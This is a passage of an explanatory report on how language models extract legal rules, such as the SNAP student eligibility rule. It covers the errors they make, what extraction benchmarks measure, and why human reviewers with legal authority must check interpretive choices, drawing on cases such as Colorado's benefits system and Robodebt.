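# Human review of legal rules extracted by AI: where it is essential and how to design it

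## Rule extraction, rules as code and human review

Rule extraction turns the text of a law or regulation into separate, structured rules that software can store or apply. A benefits agency might need the conditions of a food-assistance programme in a form that its enrolment system can run, and a bank might want every reporting duty in a financial regulation as an entry in a database. For decades people did this by hand, clause by clause. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the first draft. People's job then becomes human review, in which someone with the power to change or reject the extracted rules checks them before use.

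*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Computing Research Association in the United States, lists what extraction should recover from a regulation: whom it regulates, which actions it requires or prohibits, its conditions, exceptions and timing, and how it relates to other rules. A rule record is a single extracted rule with fields like these filled in, together with the passage it came from. The rule type field records whether the rule obliges, forbids, permits or defines something.

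### A rule about students

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The Department of Agriculture runs it through an agency long known as the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) and now called the Food and Nutrition Administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026). State agencies decide the individual applications. Most of the eligibility rules apply to every household, but students face an extra one, section 273.5 of title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (7 CFR 273.5). It makes people enrolled at least half-time in higher education ineligible unless an exemption applies. The department last amended the section in April 2019. In the eCFR, the government's continually updated online edition of the Code, the text as it stood on 10 August 2026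 yields this record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule type | Forbids |
| Who it binds | An individual enrolled at least half-time in an institution of higher education |
| What it requires | The individual may not take part in SNAP |
| Conditions | Either the school is a business, technical, trade or vocational school that normally requires a high-school diploma or equivalent for the curriculum, or the individual follows a regular curriculum at a college or university that offers degrees, whether or not it requires a diploma |
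| Exceptions | Any one of eleven. The individual: (1) is 17 or younger, or 50 or older; (2) is physically or mentally unfit; (3) receives Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash benefit; (4) enrolled through the Job Opportunities and Basic Skills programme or its successor; (5) works at least 20 hours a week for pay, or is self-employed for those hours and earns at least 20 times the federal hourly minimum wage; (6) takes part in state or federally financed work study during the regular school year; (7) is in on-the-job training; (8) cares for a dependent household member under 6; (9) cares for one aged 6 to 11, where the state agency has determined that adequate child care is not available; (10) is a single parent, enrolled full-time, with a dependent child under 12; (11) attends through one of several listed employment and training programmes |
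| Dates | Enrolment begins on the first day of the school term and continues through vacations and recess, unless the student graduates or drops out, the school suspends or expels the student, or the student does not intend to register for the next normal term (summer school aside) |
| Source passage | 7 CFR 273.5(a), (b) and (c) |

The regulation is more complicated than the table shows, and what reads as one rule needs several linked records. The phrase "shall be ineligible" forbids students to take part, but it also creates the status of "ineligible student", and paragraph (d) refers to another section for the treatment of that student's income and resources. An extractor could defensibly label the rule a definition. Under the fifth exemption, a state agency may average a student's working hours over a month, quarter, trimester or semester, but if it does, it must specify the choice in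 its state plan of operation. This exception to a prohibition on students contains both a permission and a duty for the agency. The work-study exemption starts with the month in which the term begins or the month of approval, whichever is later, and lapses over a break of a full month or more unless the student does work study during the break.

Agencies also arrange the same rule differently. A guide to CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, from the California Department of Social Services defines a student as someone who is enrolled, between 18 and 49, and physically and mentally fit. The federal text puts age and fitness among the exemptions instead. The two arrangements are logically equivalent, because turning an exception into the opposite condition changes nobody's eligibility, but a field-by-field comparison would report errors.

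That complicates scoring a machine against a gold set, meaning a set of rules that people have written or agreed on, because the scorers have to decide beforehand which differences count. They also have to look for omissions, which are rules, conditions or exceptions that are in the source but missing from the output. Coverage, a common measure, catches only some of these. It is the share of rule-bearing passages in the source for which the machine produced at least one rule. If paragraph (b) counts as a single passage, a machine that found ten exemptions but missed the one for parents of school-age children would still score full coverage on it.

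### Neither a summary nor a decision

People easily confuse extraction with summarising. FNS opens its web page for students by stating that those attending "more than half-time" are eligible only if they meet an exemption. The regulation's threshold is "at least half-time", so it also covers students taking exactly half of a full load. The looser wording does little harm on the web page, because the next answer gives the correct threshold and the purpose is to help people decide whether to read on. But software that took its condition from the opening sentence would misclassify every student at exactly half-time. A rule record has to be exact in a way that a useful summary does not, because the software running it has no further text to consult. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, by Georgetown University researchers, accordingly tested the two tasks in separate experiments.

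Extracting a rule is a separate task from applying it to a person's case. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the oldest large example of legislation in executable form, in which a group at Imperial College London put most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a simple form of logic. One of its general rules is that x is a British citizen if x was born in the United Kingdom, after the Act came into force, to a parent who qualifies. Before the program could conclude that a child called Peter was a citizen, a user had to supply the facts that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, that his father was William, and that William had the right of abode. Extraction produces the general rules but not these facts. The program can reach a wrong conclusion if a rule is faulty or if a user enters a wrong fact, such as the date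 of birth.

### Reviewing a rule and reviewing a decision

A caseworker who checks a decision has a file and an applicant whose facts can be compared with the rule. Someone who checks a rule record has two pieces of text and has to imagine the people the rule will affect. If the caseworker makes a mistake, one household gets the wrong answer and has a reason to complain. A mistake in a rule record is repeated in every office that uses the software. If the record for 273.5 lacks the ninth exemption, for example, every student who depends on it because they have an eight-year-old at home and no adequate child care is refused until someone notices the error.

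Such an error could affect many people. In a memo on the exemptions, FNS acknowledged confusion around them and cited an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that 3.3 million students were eligible for SNAP, of whom 67 percent reported not receiving it. These figures indicate how many people depend on correct exemption rules, but do not show that faulty rules kept eligible students from receiving SNAP.

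Caseworkers' mistakes also tend to vary, some in the applicant's favour and some against, while a wrong rule produces errors in the same direction each time and against the same kind of person. This makes a wrong rule hard to find by sampling decisions. An audit of a few hundred student files may include no parent of an eight-year-old, and the files it does include will look consistent.

Consistency is an advantage when the rule is right. FNS encouraged states to decide by statewide policy which schools and curriculums count as higher education, "rather than examining each individual's unique circumstance". The same reading then applies to every case, and correcting it fixes all later cases, but doesn't help the people already refused.

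*The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, by the legal scholar Laurence Diver, contrasts natural-language rules, which someone has to interpret when applying them, with self-executing code, which changes the state of the world without anyone interpreting it first. A caseworker who reads the regulation afresh for each case has a chance to notice a problem each time. With executable rules, most of that chance comes earlier, when someone reviews the record. Diver places real projects along a spectrum of automation, and the closer a system is to running unattended, the more important that early review is.

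### From the British Nationality Act to language models

The Imperial College work is also an early record of what writing legal rules by hand involves. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages during July and August 1983 without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues put the complete Act at about 500 rules. They chose the Act partly because it was self-contained and, at the time, free of case law.

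Even so, later sections of the Act kept forcing changes to earlier rules. Section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, which affects who counts as the father, so "x is a parent of y" had to become "x is a parent of y on date z", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change with it. The group left vague terms as open conditions, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". In one place the group knowingly departed from the text. The Act's wording points to an abandoned newborn being a citizen from the day of birth, but the group's rules use the day someone finds the child, because the date of birth would often be unknown. Programmers therefore made an interpretive choice, a decision between readings that the text alone does not settle.

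Sergot and colleagues wrote that a computer can rigorously derive consequences from the rules, but that there is no equally rigorous way to justify the rules themselves, which someone arrives at by trial and error. Much of the case for human review rests on this point. Software can confirm that a program follows from its rules, but whether those rules match the Act depends on what its English sentences mean.

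Three decades later, governments took up the idea as a way to reform lawmaking. For the New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018), a small team of tax officials, legislative drafters, policy staff and a software developer spent three weeks testing the approach on two existing pieces of legislation. They found a chain of translations in which each group reworked the previous group's output without fully knowing how it had been produced, and could misinterpret it or introduce errors. Existing law was difficult to convert into code if it had not been written with computers in mind, and not all of it was suitable. They proposed that drafters, policy analysts and developers write the law and its executable form together.

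The New Zealand team coined the name "rules as code", according to *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), the OECD paper that spread the idea to other governments. Diver notes that there is no settled consensus on what the term covers. A workable definition is publishing or maintaining legal rules in a form that computers can execute, alongside the text. Mohun and Roberts want the government to issue that version, so that companies and agencies no longer each make their own. They leave open how to find and correct errors in the coded form.

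Rule extraction, by contrast, starts from existing law, most of it drafted for human readers, and anyone who needs the rules can do it, with or without the lawmaker's approval. In *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT*, two Canadian government lawyers, Perron and Logie (2024), showed how much judgement this takes even on a small scale. They encoded a single definition, "navigable water", which they had picked because its language looked simple. One wrote the code, the other checked the modelling decisions, and they went through successive versions with comments from other lawyers and subject experts. They concluded that encoding involves statutory interpretation and that rule makers should validate the result before anyone relies on it. The ChatGPT output they compared with their own contained significant errors.

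Models have improved a great deal since then, but the larger change is in how people and models divide the work. The Georgetown researchers hoped that people could become "logic and code reviewers instead of programmers". Reviewing clearly takes less work, but Sadri was bound to find section 47 sooner or later while writing the rule on parents, because the writing forced her to go through the whole Act. A reviewer who receives a finished record isn't forced to do that. The record contains only what the model found, so the reviewer has to go back to the source to learn what it missed.

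### What people use extracted rules for

Extracted rules affect individuals most directly in benefits systems, where a rule can decide whether a household gets help with food. Companies want extracted rules for compliance. Chaudhri and colleagues describe work on checking cross-border payments against sanctions lists. They also describe Symbium, a firm that has encoded parts of California's permitting regulations to automate permits for home solar panels.

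A newer use is to set limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The CODORD programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, aims to translate obligations, permissions and prohibitions from ordinary language into logic automatically. The agency announced it under the title "Teaching AI What it Should and Shouldn't Do".

Governments also use AI to review their existing regulations. Virginia began a pilot in 2025 that searches regulations and guidance for contradictions, redundancies and faulty cross-references, though Chaudhri and colleagues caution that much of the state's reported reduction in requirements came before the AI system. If an analyst checks the source before proposing a repeal, an error in this kind of review may waste an afternoon, whereas the same error in a benefits system can leave a student without food assistance for several months.

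Opinions differ on how much checking extracted rules need. Chaudhri and colleagues say that earlier models required extensive expert validation, and that newer ones extract structure from complex regulations far more reliably, so parts of the work may be open to automation. They still call expert validation "essential". A cheaper alternative is a model judge, a language model that scores or criticises another model's output. It avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, who are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence available to them contradicts it. Triage is a middle course in which reviewers sort extracted rules by risk and read the riskiest most closely, but it works only if someone can tell which rules those are. Any agency or company with a few thousand new rule records therefore has to decide whether a person must check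 them before use, and if so, which parts.

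## How extraction pipelines work and which errors they make

Extraction systems usually run a pipeline, a chain of steps in which each step works on the output of the one before, rather than asking a model for all of a regulation's rules at once. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline, Policy→Tests, in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Datla, Vurity and colleagues built it to turn policy documents into rules that software can test, and tried it on part of a voluntary risk framework from NIST (the US standards institute), Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, the US HIPAA privacy rule for health data, and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI. The SNAP student rule was not among these documents, but it is a good example for showing what each step could get wrong.

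### Policy→Tests, step by step

The pipeline begins by splitting a document into passages and giving each one an identifier, so that every rule can be traced to its source. Datla and colleagues tried three sizes of passage. Single sentences left out qualifiers in neighbouring sentences. When they added the neighbours to each sentence, the passages overlapped and the model stated the same rule several times. Whole paragraphs worked best. Splitting by paragraph would keep the eleven exemptions in the student rule together, but the half-time threshold is in a different paragraph, so a model given only the exemptions would miss it.

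An optional second step, clause mining, uses ordinary pattern-matching code, not a language model, to narrow the text to passages that probably contain a rule. The code searches for words such as "shall" and "must", signs of an exception, named actors, numbers, deadlines and cross-references, and gives less weight to definitions. This saves money, but Datla and colleagues warn that it can miss obligations that lack these cues or run over several bullet points. It could miss the student exemptions for both reasons, since they form a numbered list of short phrases, few of which the code would flag on their own.

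Next, a language model fills in the schema, the fixed list of fields that makes up a rule record. It receives a passage and a few worked examples, and writes down whom the rule binds, what it requires, its conditions and exceptions, the harm it guards against and the evidence that would show compliance. A format check then rejects any record that lacks a required field. Conditions and exceptions are optional, which is sensible because many rules have none, but this means a student record with an empty exceptions field would pass.

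A model judge then checks the record for a missing harm, an empty scope, evidence that nobody could verify, and requirements that conflict with their own exceptions. If it finds a fault, another model makes the smallest edit that repairs it. These checks mostly test whether the record makes sense on its own, so they could miss an omitted exemption if a student record listed ten instead of eleven.

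The contradiction check, also optional, translates the rules into logical statements and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true. The solver reports rules that require and forbid the same thing in overlapping situations. For example, it would catch the conflict if one record obliged a state agency to average students' working hours and another forbade it, but it would miss a wrong record that contradicts no other.

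Finally, the pipeline merges duplicates, first those with identical fields and then those with very similar meanings. This spares reviewers a lot of repetition, but it can also delete a rule. Datla and colleagues give an example of merging from Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which concerns using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The model had extracted one duty to verify and document that other data would not suffice, and another to make sure that the processing records explain why the sensitive data were necessary. The pipeline combined them into one rule. A lawyer might well keep them apart, because a company could meet the first duty and still leave the explanation out of its processing records.

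Two further steps label which rules are testable and write test prompts for some of them. Across the four documents, the pipeline found 225 candidate passages, extracted 475 rules and kept 385 after merging, for about $20 in model fees. (The paper's own totals are higher because they include a fifth source that its tables don't list.) When the team used three of the HIPAA rules to restrict an AI assistant, its violation rate over 60 test prompts fell from 34 percent to 5 percent. We can learn little from that result about the rules the pipeline failed to extract.

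### What the scores measure

The team scored the output against gold sets that people had written for each document.

| Document | Rule-bearing passages in the gold set | Coverage | Passage F1 | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST risk framework | 33 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA privacy rule | 43 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 71 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

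About 47 of the 167 rule-bearing passages in the four documents yielded no rule, according to the coverage figures. In a few of these, the rule may have been extracted but given the wrong citation, because the scoring matches rules to passages by citation and would count such a rule as missing. Coverage can also understate omissions, because it doesn't detect rules missing from a passage that yielded at least one.

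F1 also accounts for false alarms. It combines precision, the share of the machine's chosen passages that contain a rule, with recall, the share of rule-bearing passages that it chose. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a low value of either pulls the score down. The F1 figure for the AI Act looks too high, so coverage is the safer number to rely on. Coverage amounts to recall here, and with a recall of 0.55, F1 cannot exceed 0.71 even if the machine never picks a wrong passage.

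Field similarity measures how well the records' contents match the gold set. For the actor, one shared item is enough for a full score. For requirements, conditions and exceptions, a language model rates the similarity between 0 and 1. The abstract describes the rules as closely matching strong human baselines, which is hard to reconcile with average scores between 0.24 and 0.30. Harmless differences in wording may explain some of the gap, and the human annotators did not fully agree about actors either.

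Missing passages don't explain the low field similarity, though. In a separate comparison of two models, the better one, GPT-5-mini, reached a coverage of 0.94 after judging and repair but a field similarity of only 0.39. Conditions scored 0.43 and requirements 0.56. Exceptions scored 0.93, probably because most passages have no exceptions and two empty fields match perfectly. A high score on exceptions can therefore hide poor performance on the passages that contain them.

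In the same comparison, later steps sometimes reduced coverage. The fractions fit a document with 71 rule-bearing passages, which must be the Microsoft standard. GPT-5-mini covered 66 of them at first, 67 after judging and repair, and 63 after merging. The older GPT-4o-mini started at 63 and fell to 57 after judging and repair. Datla and colleagues write that judging and repair improved coverage for both models, but in their own figures it improved only for GPT-5-mini. An agency that adds a clean-up step should measure coverage again afterwards.

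### The Georgetown experiments

In 2025, Digital Government Hub published four experiments that tested GPT-4o and chatbots from 2024 directly on benefits rules. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because those systems are dated, but they separated several tasks that later studies often combine.

In the first experiment, the Georgetown researchers asked chatbots about eligibility for SNAP and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, without supplying any documents. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers averaged a little over 4 for being current and specific to the state, and about 3 for completeness. In the second, they gave GPT-4o the official policy manuals, with software that retrieved relevant passages for each question. They asked 19 questions about each programme in each of six states, which produced 228 answers. On average, the SNAP answers scored 4.4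 for accuracy and 2.4 for completeness, and the Medicaid answers scored 4.6 and 2.6. Georgia's SNAP answers scored only 1.7 for completeness, although the researchers described its manual as well documented and easy to understand.

The two people who gave these scores knew the documents but were not experts in the states' policies. Their lack of policy expertise matters more for completeness than for accuracy, because a rater can check a statement by finding it in the manual but has to know the whole subject to notice what an answer left out. The true completeness may therefore have been even lower. However, some of the prompts limited the answer to 500 words, too few for any model to cover a manual of several hundred pages.

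The third experiment came closest to rule extraction. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to identify the rules in a manual, the results changed with the wording of the request. They then wrote a template by hand, listing the rules they wanted, and had the model fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got none of the income and asset limits right without the manuals. When given the manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. The exceptions included the certification period in Georgia (how long a household stays approved before it must renew) and the deductions in Pennsylvania.

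This is an impressive result, but people had already identified the rules when they made the template, and that is the step where omissions happen. A model that fills in every blank correctly may still be poor at finding rules in a manual that have no blank in the template.

In the fourth experiment, the Georgetown researchers had GPT-4o write a program for a small part of Georgia's SNAP policy, the rules on who must register for work. A short prompt produced incorrect output, and a detailed prompt produced partly correct output. In a third method, the model summarised the policy, wrote the logic in structured plain language, and then wrote the code. This did worse than the detailed prompt, contrary to the researchers' expectations, because mistakes from each stage carried over into the next. The final program did not run because the model had not defined "head of household" in the second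 stage as something to ask the applicant about.

### Newer tests

Software can now find sentences that contain rules fairly reliably, at least for narrow kinds of rule. *EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,253 sentences from 136 pieces of EU legislation and tested whether software could pick out those that oblige someone to report to an authority. The test portion contained 263 such sentences. A keyword search found 60 of them, with 6 false alarms. A small language model with five worked examples in its prompt found 246, with 137 false alarms. After training on the dataset, a model of the same size found 241, with 37 false alarms (an F1 of 0.89).

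The largest model in this study had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably do better. But the dataset has only two ordinary sentences for every reporting duty. Real legislation has more, which leaves more room for false alarms. The keyword result is a warning for any pipeline that starts with a filter. The pipeline in *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025), for instance, first searches for "shall", "must" and a few similar words and sends only the matching sentences to the language model, so a duty phrased in some other way never reaches the model.

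Filling in the fields is harder. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models translated the complaint-handling section of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic, a notation for duties, prohibitions and permissions in which one rule can override another. Experts had written 52 rules for the same text. OpenAI's o3 matched both the conclusion and the conditions of 36 of them, or 69 percent, and no other model or method in the study matched more. For another eight, o3 produced a rule with the right conclusion but the wrong conditions, and for the remaining eight it produced no rule with the right conclusion.

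Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, used GPT-4o to turn state data breach laws into Python code. They scored each paragraph with 22 automatic tests that compared the generated fields with a human version. The code passed 89.4 percent of the tests, but a paragraph is right only if it passes all of them, and only 40 percent did so on the first attempt. With three attempts, 62 percent of paragraphs had at least one fully correct version, though a user would still have to know which one it was. The scoring was strict, however, and a field had to use nearly the same words as the human version to pass.

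Exemptions were among the weakest fields. The code passed 85.9 percent of the tests on them but correctly reproduced only 37.5 percent of the exemptions that were present. As with the exceptions in Policy→Tests, the many paragraphs without an exemption raise the average. Anyone buying an extraction tool should ask for its score on passages that contain an exception.

Studies can also seem to disagree when they measure different things. Policy→Tests had its worst results on the AI Act, but Dal Pont and colleagues had their best. Their legal experts judged the conditions and exceptions correct in 89 percent of the AI Act sentences they sampled, compared with 45 percent for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The samples were small, about 30 sentences per law, and the team had first developed its prompts on the AI Act. More importantly, the experts judged the obligations the model had extracted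 and did not count the ones it had missed. Policy→Tests did poorly on the AI Act because it skipped nearly half of the passages.

Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests better coverage, but some of it still doesn't measure the quality of the rules separately. *SAGE* (2026), a system for companies' internal guidelines, extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents, with 82.6 percent coverage and a 3.2 percent hallucination rate. Its own consistency check found gaps in 26.7 percent of the rules and contradictions in 2.9 percent. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) turns regulations into code and has the model repeatedly check its own work. Its F1 scores on compliance assessments were 3.1 to 12.3 points higher than those of competing systems, but these assessments depend on more than the quality of the rules.

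*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest extraction among these studies, which used GPT-5-mini to extract about 676,000 provisions from nearly 40,000 proposed and final US rules. People checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps in the project and found 95 percent of them correct. That is reassuring about the labels, but checking them cannot reveal provisions the model skipped.

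Most of these scores come from models well behind the best available in December 2026. Newer models will have lower error rates, but the same kinds of error recur across studies.

### Eight errors in the student rule

The table illustrates the main kinds of error, using 7 CFR 273.5 as the example. Its last column concerns a reviewer who sees the extracted records but not the regulation.

| Error | Example | Could a reader of the output alone notice? |
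|---|---|---|
| Omitted rule | No record of the state agency's duty to specify in its state plan that it averages working hours | No |
| Dropped exception | Ten exemptions, without the one for carers of a child aged 6 to 11 | No, unless the reader already knows the rule |
| Softened qualifier | "At least 20 hours a week" of paid work becomes "part-time work" | Sometimes, if the wording is suspiciously vague |
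| Reversed rule type | The agency "may" average working hours becomes "must" | Seldom, unless the result is absurd or contradicts another record |
| Wrong scope | All eleven exemptions lapse over a month-long break, instead of only the one for work study | Sometimes, with knowledge of the subject |
| Lost cross-reference or definition | No link to the section on an ineligible student's income | Only if a term or citation is left hanging |
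| Outdated text | The record follows the section as it stood before the amendment of April 2019 | Only if the record carries a version date |
| Invented condition | The student must also have passing grades | Sometimes, because the condition is visible, but it may sound reasonable |

Some errors are obvious because the program fails to run. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which a model from January 2024 caused such a failure by calling a function that did not exist. In other attempts, the program ran and looked plausible but was wrong. One program contained a check that always passed and left out the period during which the rule applied. All eight errors in the table can go unnoticed in this way. For example, a program that wrongly contains ten exemptions will still run.

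Invented conditions are the easiest errors to catch once the reviewer has the source, because the reviewer can check whether the condition appears in the passage cited in the record. They often arise when the model lacks the right text. In the third Georgetown experiment, the model gave the wrong certification period for Georgia because the relevant page was missing from the document collection and it answered anyway. Such errors are hard to notice from the output alone, since the value is of the expected kind and in the expected place.

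Outdated text is harder to catch because the record may match the passage it cites perfectly, so the reviewer has to check whether the passage is still the law. California's Medicaid manual, one of those in the Georgetown collection, included scanned pages on which someone had crossed out revoked policy in pen. Software that converts the scan to text may well lose the pen line, which a person reading the page would see.

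Errors of rule type seem to be the easiest to fix. With an early version of their prompt, Horner and colleagues got a rule that obliged a telephone company to close a complaint when the customer agreed, although the code only permitted it. After they improved the instructions, the models labelled every duty, prohibition and permission correctly. Datla and colleagues, however, still list the blurring of "may", "should" and "shall" among the failures of Policy→Tests. Such errors are hard to notice. A state agency that reads "must average" where the regulation only permits averaging would have no reason to doubt the rule and would lose that choice.

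Softened qualifiers tend to go unnoticed because the resulting sentence still reads like a plausible rule. In the fourth Georgetown experiment, the model's plain-language logic exempted every caretaker from work registration, while Georgia's policy exempted only those who cared for an incapacitated person or a child under six.

When a model gets a rule's scope wrong, it has often taken a passage out of context. When asked for Georgia's general SNAP criteria, GPT-4o replied that applicants had to be between 53 and 59, live with someone under 18 and be fit for employment, among other things. These fragments appear to come from provisions on work requirements. Anyone who knows SNAP would reject the answer, since the programme isn't limited to people in their fifties. Catching a subtler mistake, such as extending the work-study break rule to all students, would take a reader who knows the relevant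 section.

Definitions cause errors because they are usually separate from the rules that use them. *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) gives an example from Chinese financial regulation. Article 19 of a guideline bars listed companies from disclosing a plan for a "high" issue of bonus shares if earnings per share would afterwards fall below 0.2 yuan. Article 17 defines "high" as at least five new shares for every ten, counting only bonus shares and shares issued from the company's reserves. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B both coded the rule wrongly. One program tested whether total share capital had grown by half, whatever the reason for the growth. The threshold looks right because five new shares for every ten is an increase of half, so a reader would have to check Article 17 to discover that the program counts shares it should exclude.

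Dropped exceptions do the most obvious harm in a benefits system. The Georgetown summary of Georgia's work rules listed people aged 51 to 59 as required to register but omitted the exemptions for those who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. Exceptions within exceptions are particularly difficult. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on applying rules rather than extracting them. The models got all 43 simple eligibility cases right but failed when they had to combine several clauses under nested exceptions. Extracting such a provision also requires a model to read that structure correctly.

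Omissions of whole rules are the hardest errors to detect, though a careful reader can occasionally notice them. In one output that Horner and colleagues discuss, the model listed four situations in which a company may close a complaint but left out the rule that it must otherwise keep the complaint open. A reader who asks what happens in every other situation will find no answer in the output. The missing duty about the state plan is harder to notice because the other records of the student rule work without it and nothing in them suggests that it exists.

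Omitted rules are harder to find than the other errors in the table, even when the reviewer has the source. For every other error, the reviewer can use the record to find the relevant passage, and needs only that passage and perhaps a definition to check it. To find an omitted rule, the reviewer has to go through the regulation and check whether the output covers each sentence, which is much closer to the work the machine was supposed to save.

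### Colorado's benefits system

People make these errors too, and did so on a large scale long before language models. In September 2004, Colorado began using a new computer system to decide eligibility for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. Programmers had translated state and federal rules into code by hand. According to Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system over the next two and a half years, and it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

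Some of the rules had no basis in law. The system denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law contained. It also cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, in violation of Colorado law. The first error is what this report calls an invented condition. Someone comparing the code with the statute could have found it, because the statute had no such limits. But income limits are common in benefits programmes, so a caseworker looking only at the screen had little reason to question this one.

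## Interpretive choices that need a person with legal authority

Comparing the code with the statute would have exposed Colorado's invented income limits, but it helps less when a statute supports more than one reading. A reviewer may then find no mistake in the record and still have no right to approve it, because approval settles how the law will apply to everyone whose case the software handles. The strongest argument for human review starts from such provisions:

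1. Encoding a provision often means choosing between readings.
2. The choice changes what people owe or receive.
3. Such choices belong to bodies that have the legal authority to make them and must answer for them.
4. A person acting for such a body must therefore make the choice or adopt it.

This argument for human review would hold even if a model extracted every rule perfectly wherever the text allows only one answer. But it applies only to rules that involve a choice, so the amount of review it justifies depends on how common those rules are.

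### Three coders and the Copyright Act

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes a late-2020 experiment in which three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately encoded the same parts of the Copyright Act 1968. In the first week they had up to seven and a half hours to encode four exceptions to copyright infringement, which allow "fair dealing" with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They could not talk to each other. They wrote in Turnip, a language that implements the defeasible deontic logic Horner and colleagues also used. A Turnip coder first defines "atoms", mostly named statements that can be true or false, and then combines them into if–then rules.

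The coders' atoms were 4.27 percent similar on average. At the start of the second week, the coders met for two hours and agreed on a list of key atoms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it, and their atoms were 57.64 percent similar.

Similarity is the number of atoms two coders share, divided by the average length of their lists. For one pair in the first week it was 1.26 percent, or roughly one shared atom between lists of 60 and 106. The measure compares names, so two coders who had the same idea but named it differently count as disagreeing. When the researchers tidied up capital letters, filler words, tenses and some faulty rule structures, the first week's figure rose from 4.27 to 39.62 percent, and the second week's rose to 84.86 percent. Much of the initial disagreement was therefore about labels. Some of the second week's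 improvement is also to be expected, because people who have just agreed on a list of names tend to use them.

Whole rules matched much less often. The coders had none in common in the first week and 1.01 percent in the second. After the tidying, those figures rose to 16.85 and 38.72 percent. They also overstate the legal disagreement, because Turnip allows several ways of writing the same rule. For a right that does not extend to computer programs, one coder put the exclusion among the conditions and another wrote a separate rule that overrides the main one, and both versions work.

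Some of the differences did concern the law. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two coders recorded these as obligations, while the third recorded them as statements that impose no duty. In the versions Witt and colleagues print, only one coder has an entry for how substantial the copied part is, although the others may have covered it in another rule.

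The experiment supports the claim that trained people working from the same text make different choices and can't see this until someone compares their work. That is the reason for double encoding, in which two people encode a provision independently and then settle their differences. The experiment doesn't show how often lawyers would disagree about a benefits rule, because it had only three participants, who already worked on the same project, and it used different provisions each week and had no comparison group.

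Coders can agree on an encoding that is wrong. One coder treated "research or study" as a single atom, while another separated the two. Separating them fits the case law better, because an Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. If all three coders had met and agreed on the combined atom, their similarity score would have risen, but their code would have moved further from the court's reading.

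### Why statutes leave choices

Drafters often use vague terms on purpose, so that courts can apply a law to situations nobody foresaw. The Copyright Act requires "sufficient acknowledgement" of a work in some cases, and the SNAP student rule depends on whether "adequate" child care is available. Some cases clearly meet these standards and others clearly don't, but the text doesn't fix the boundary between them.

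A law can also be syntactically ambiguous, meaning that each word may be clear but the structure of the sentence is not. If a law grants a payment to "students and apprentices under 21", a programmer has to decide whether the age limit also applies to students. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis that found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision. Some readings were stronger than others, and a court would presumably dismiss most of them, but code can implement only one.

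Non-exhaustive lists cause trouble. To decide whether someone has authorised an infringement, a court must take into account matters that "include" the person's power to prevent it, their relationship with the infringer, and whether they took reasonable steps to avoid it. A program that tests only these three matters wrongly treats the list as exhaustive. Extraction can easily produce this error because a record with three conditions looks complete.

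Even when the meaning of a rule is settled, the answer can still depend on facts that nobody can know in advance, such as what a particular news report did to acknowledge its source. Australian agencies also can't ask a court to approve their code beforehand because, as Witt and colleagues explain, the federal courts can hear a matter only if there is an immediate right, duty or liability to determine.

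### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover social security payments it believed it had overpaid. These payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals that employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The system spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. Anyone who could not explain the difference could end up with a debt.

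In a hypothetical case, a single person without children earned A$1,200 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, lost the job, and received Newstart Allowance (then the main unemployment benefit) for the second half. According to the 2016 rates published by Services Australia, the full payment was A$528.70 a fortnight. The first A$104 of fortnightly income did not reduce the payment, each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. This person had no income while on the benefit, reported none, and correctly received the full amount for 13 fortnights.

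Now suppose the employer's tax record gives the whole year as the period of employment. The total of A$15,600, divided by 26, is A$600 a fortnight. On that income, the payment should have been lower by

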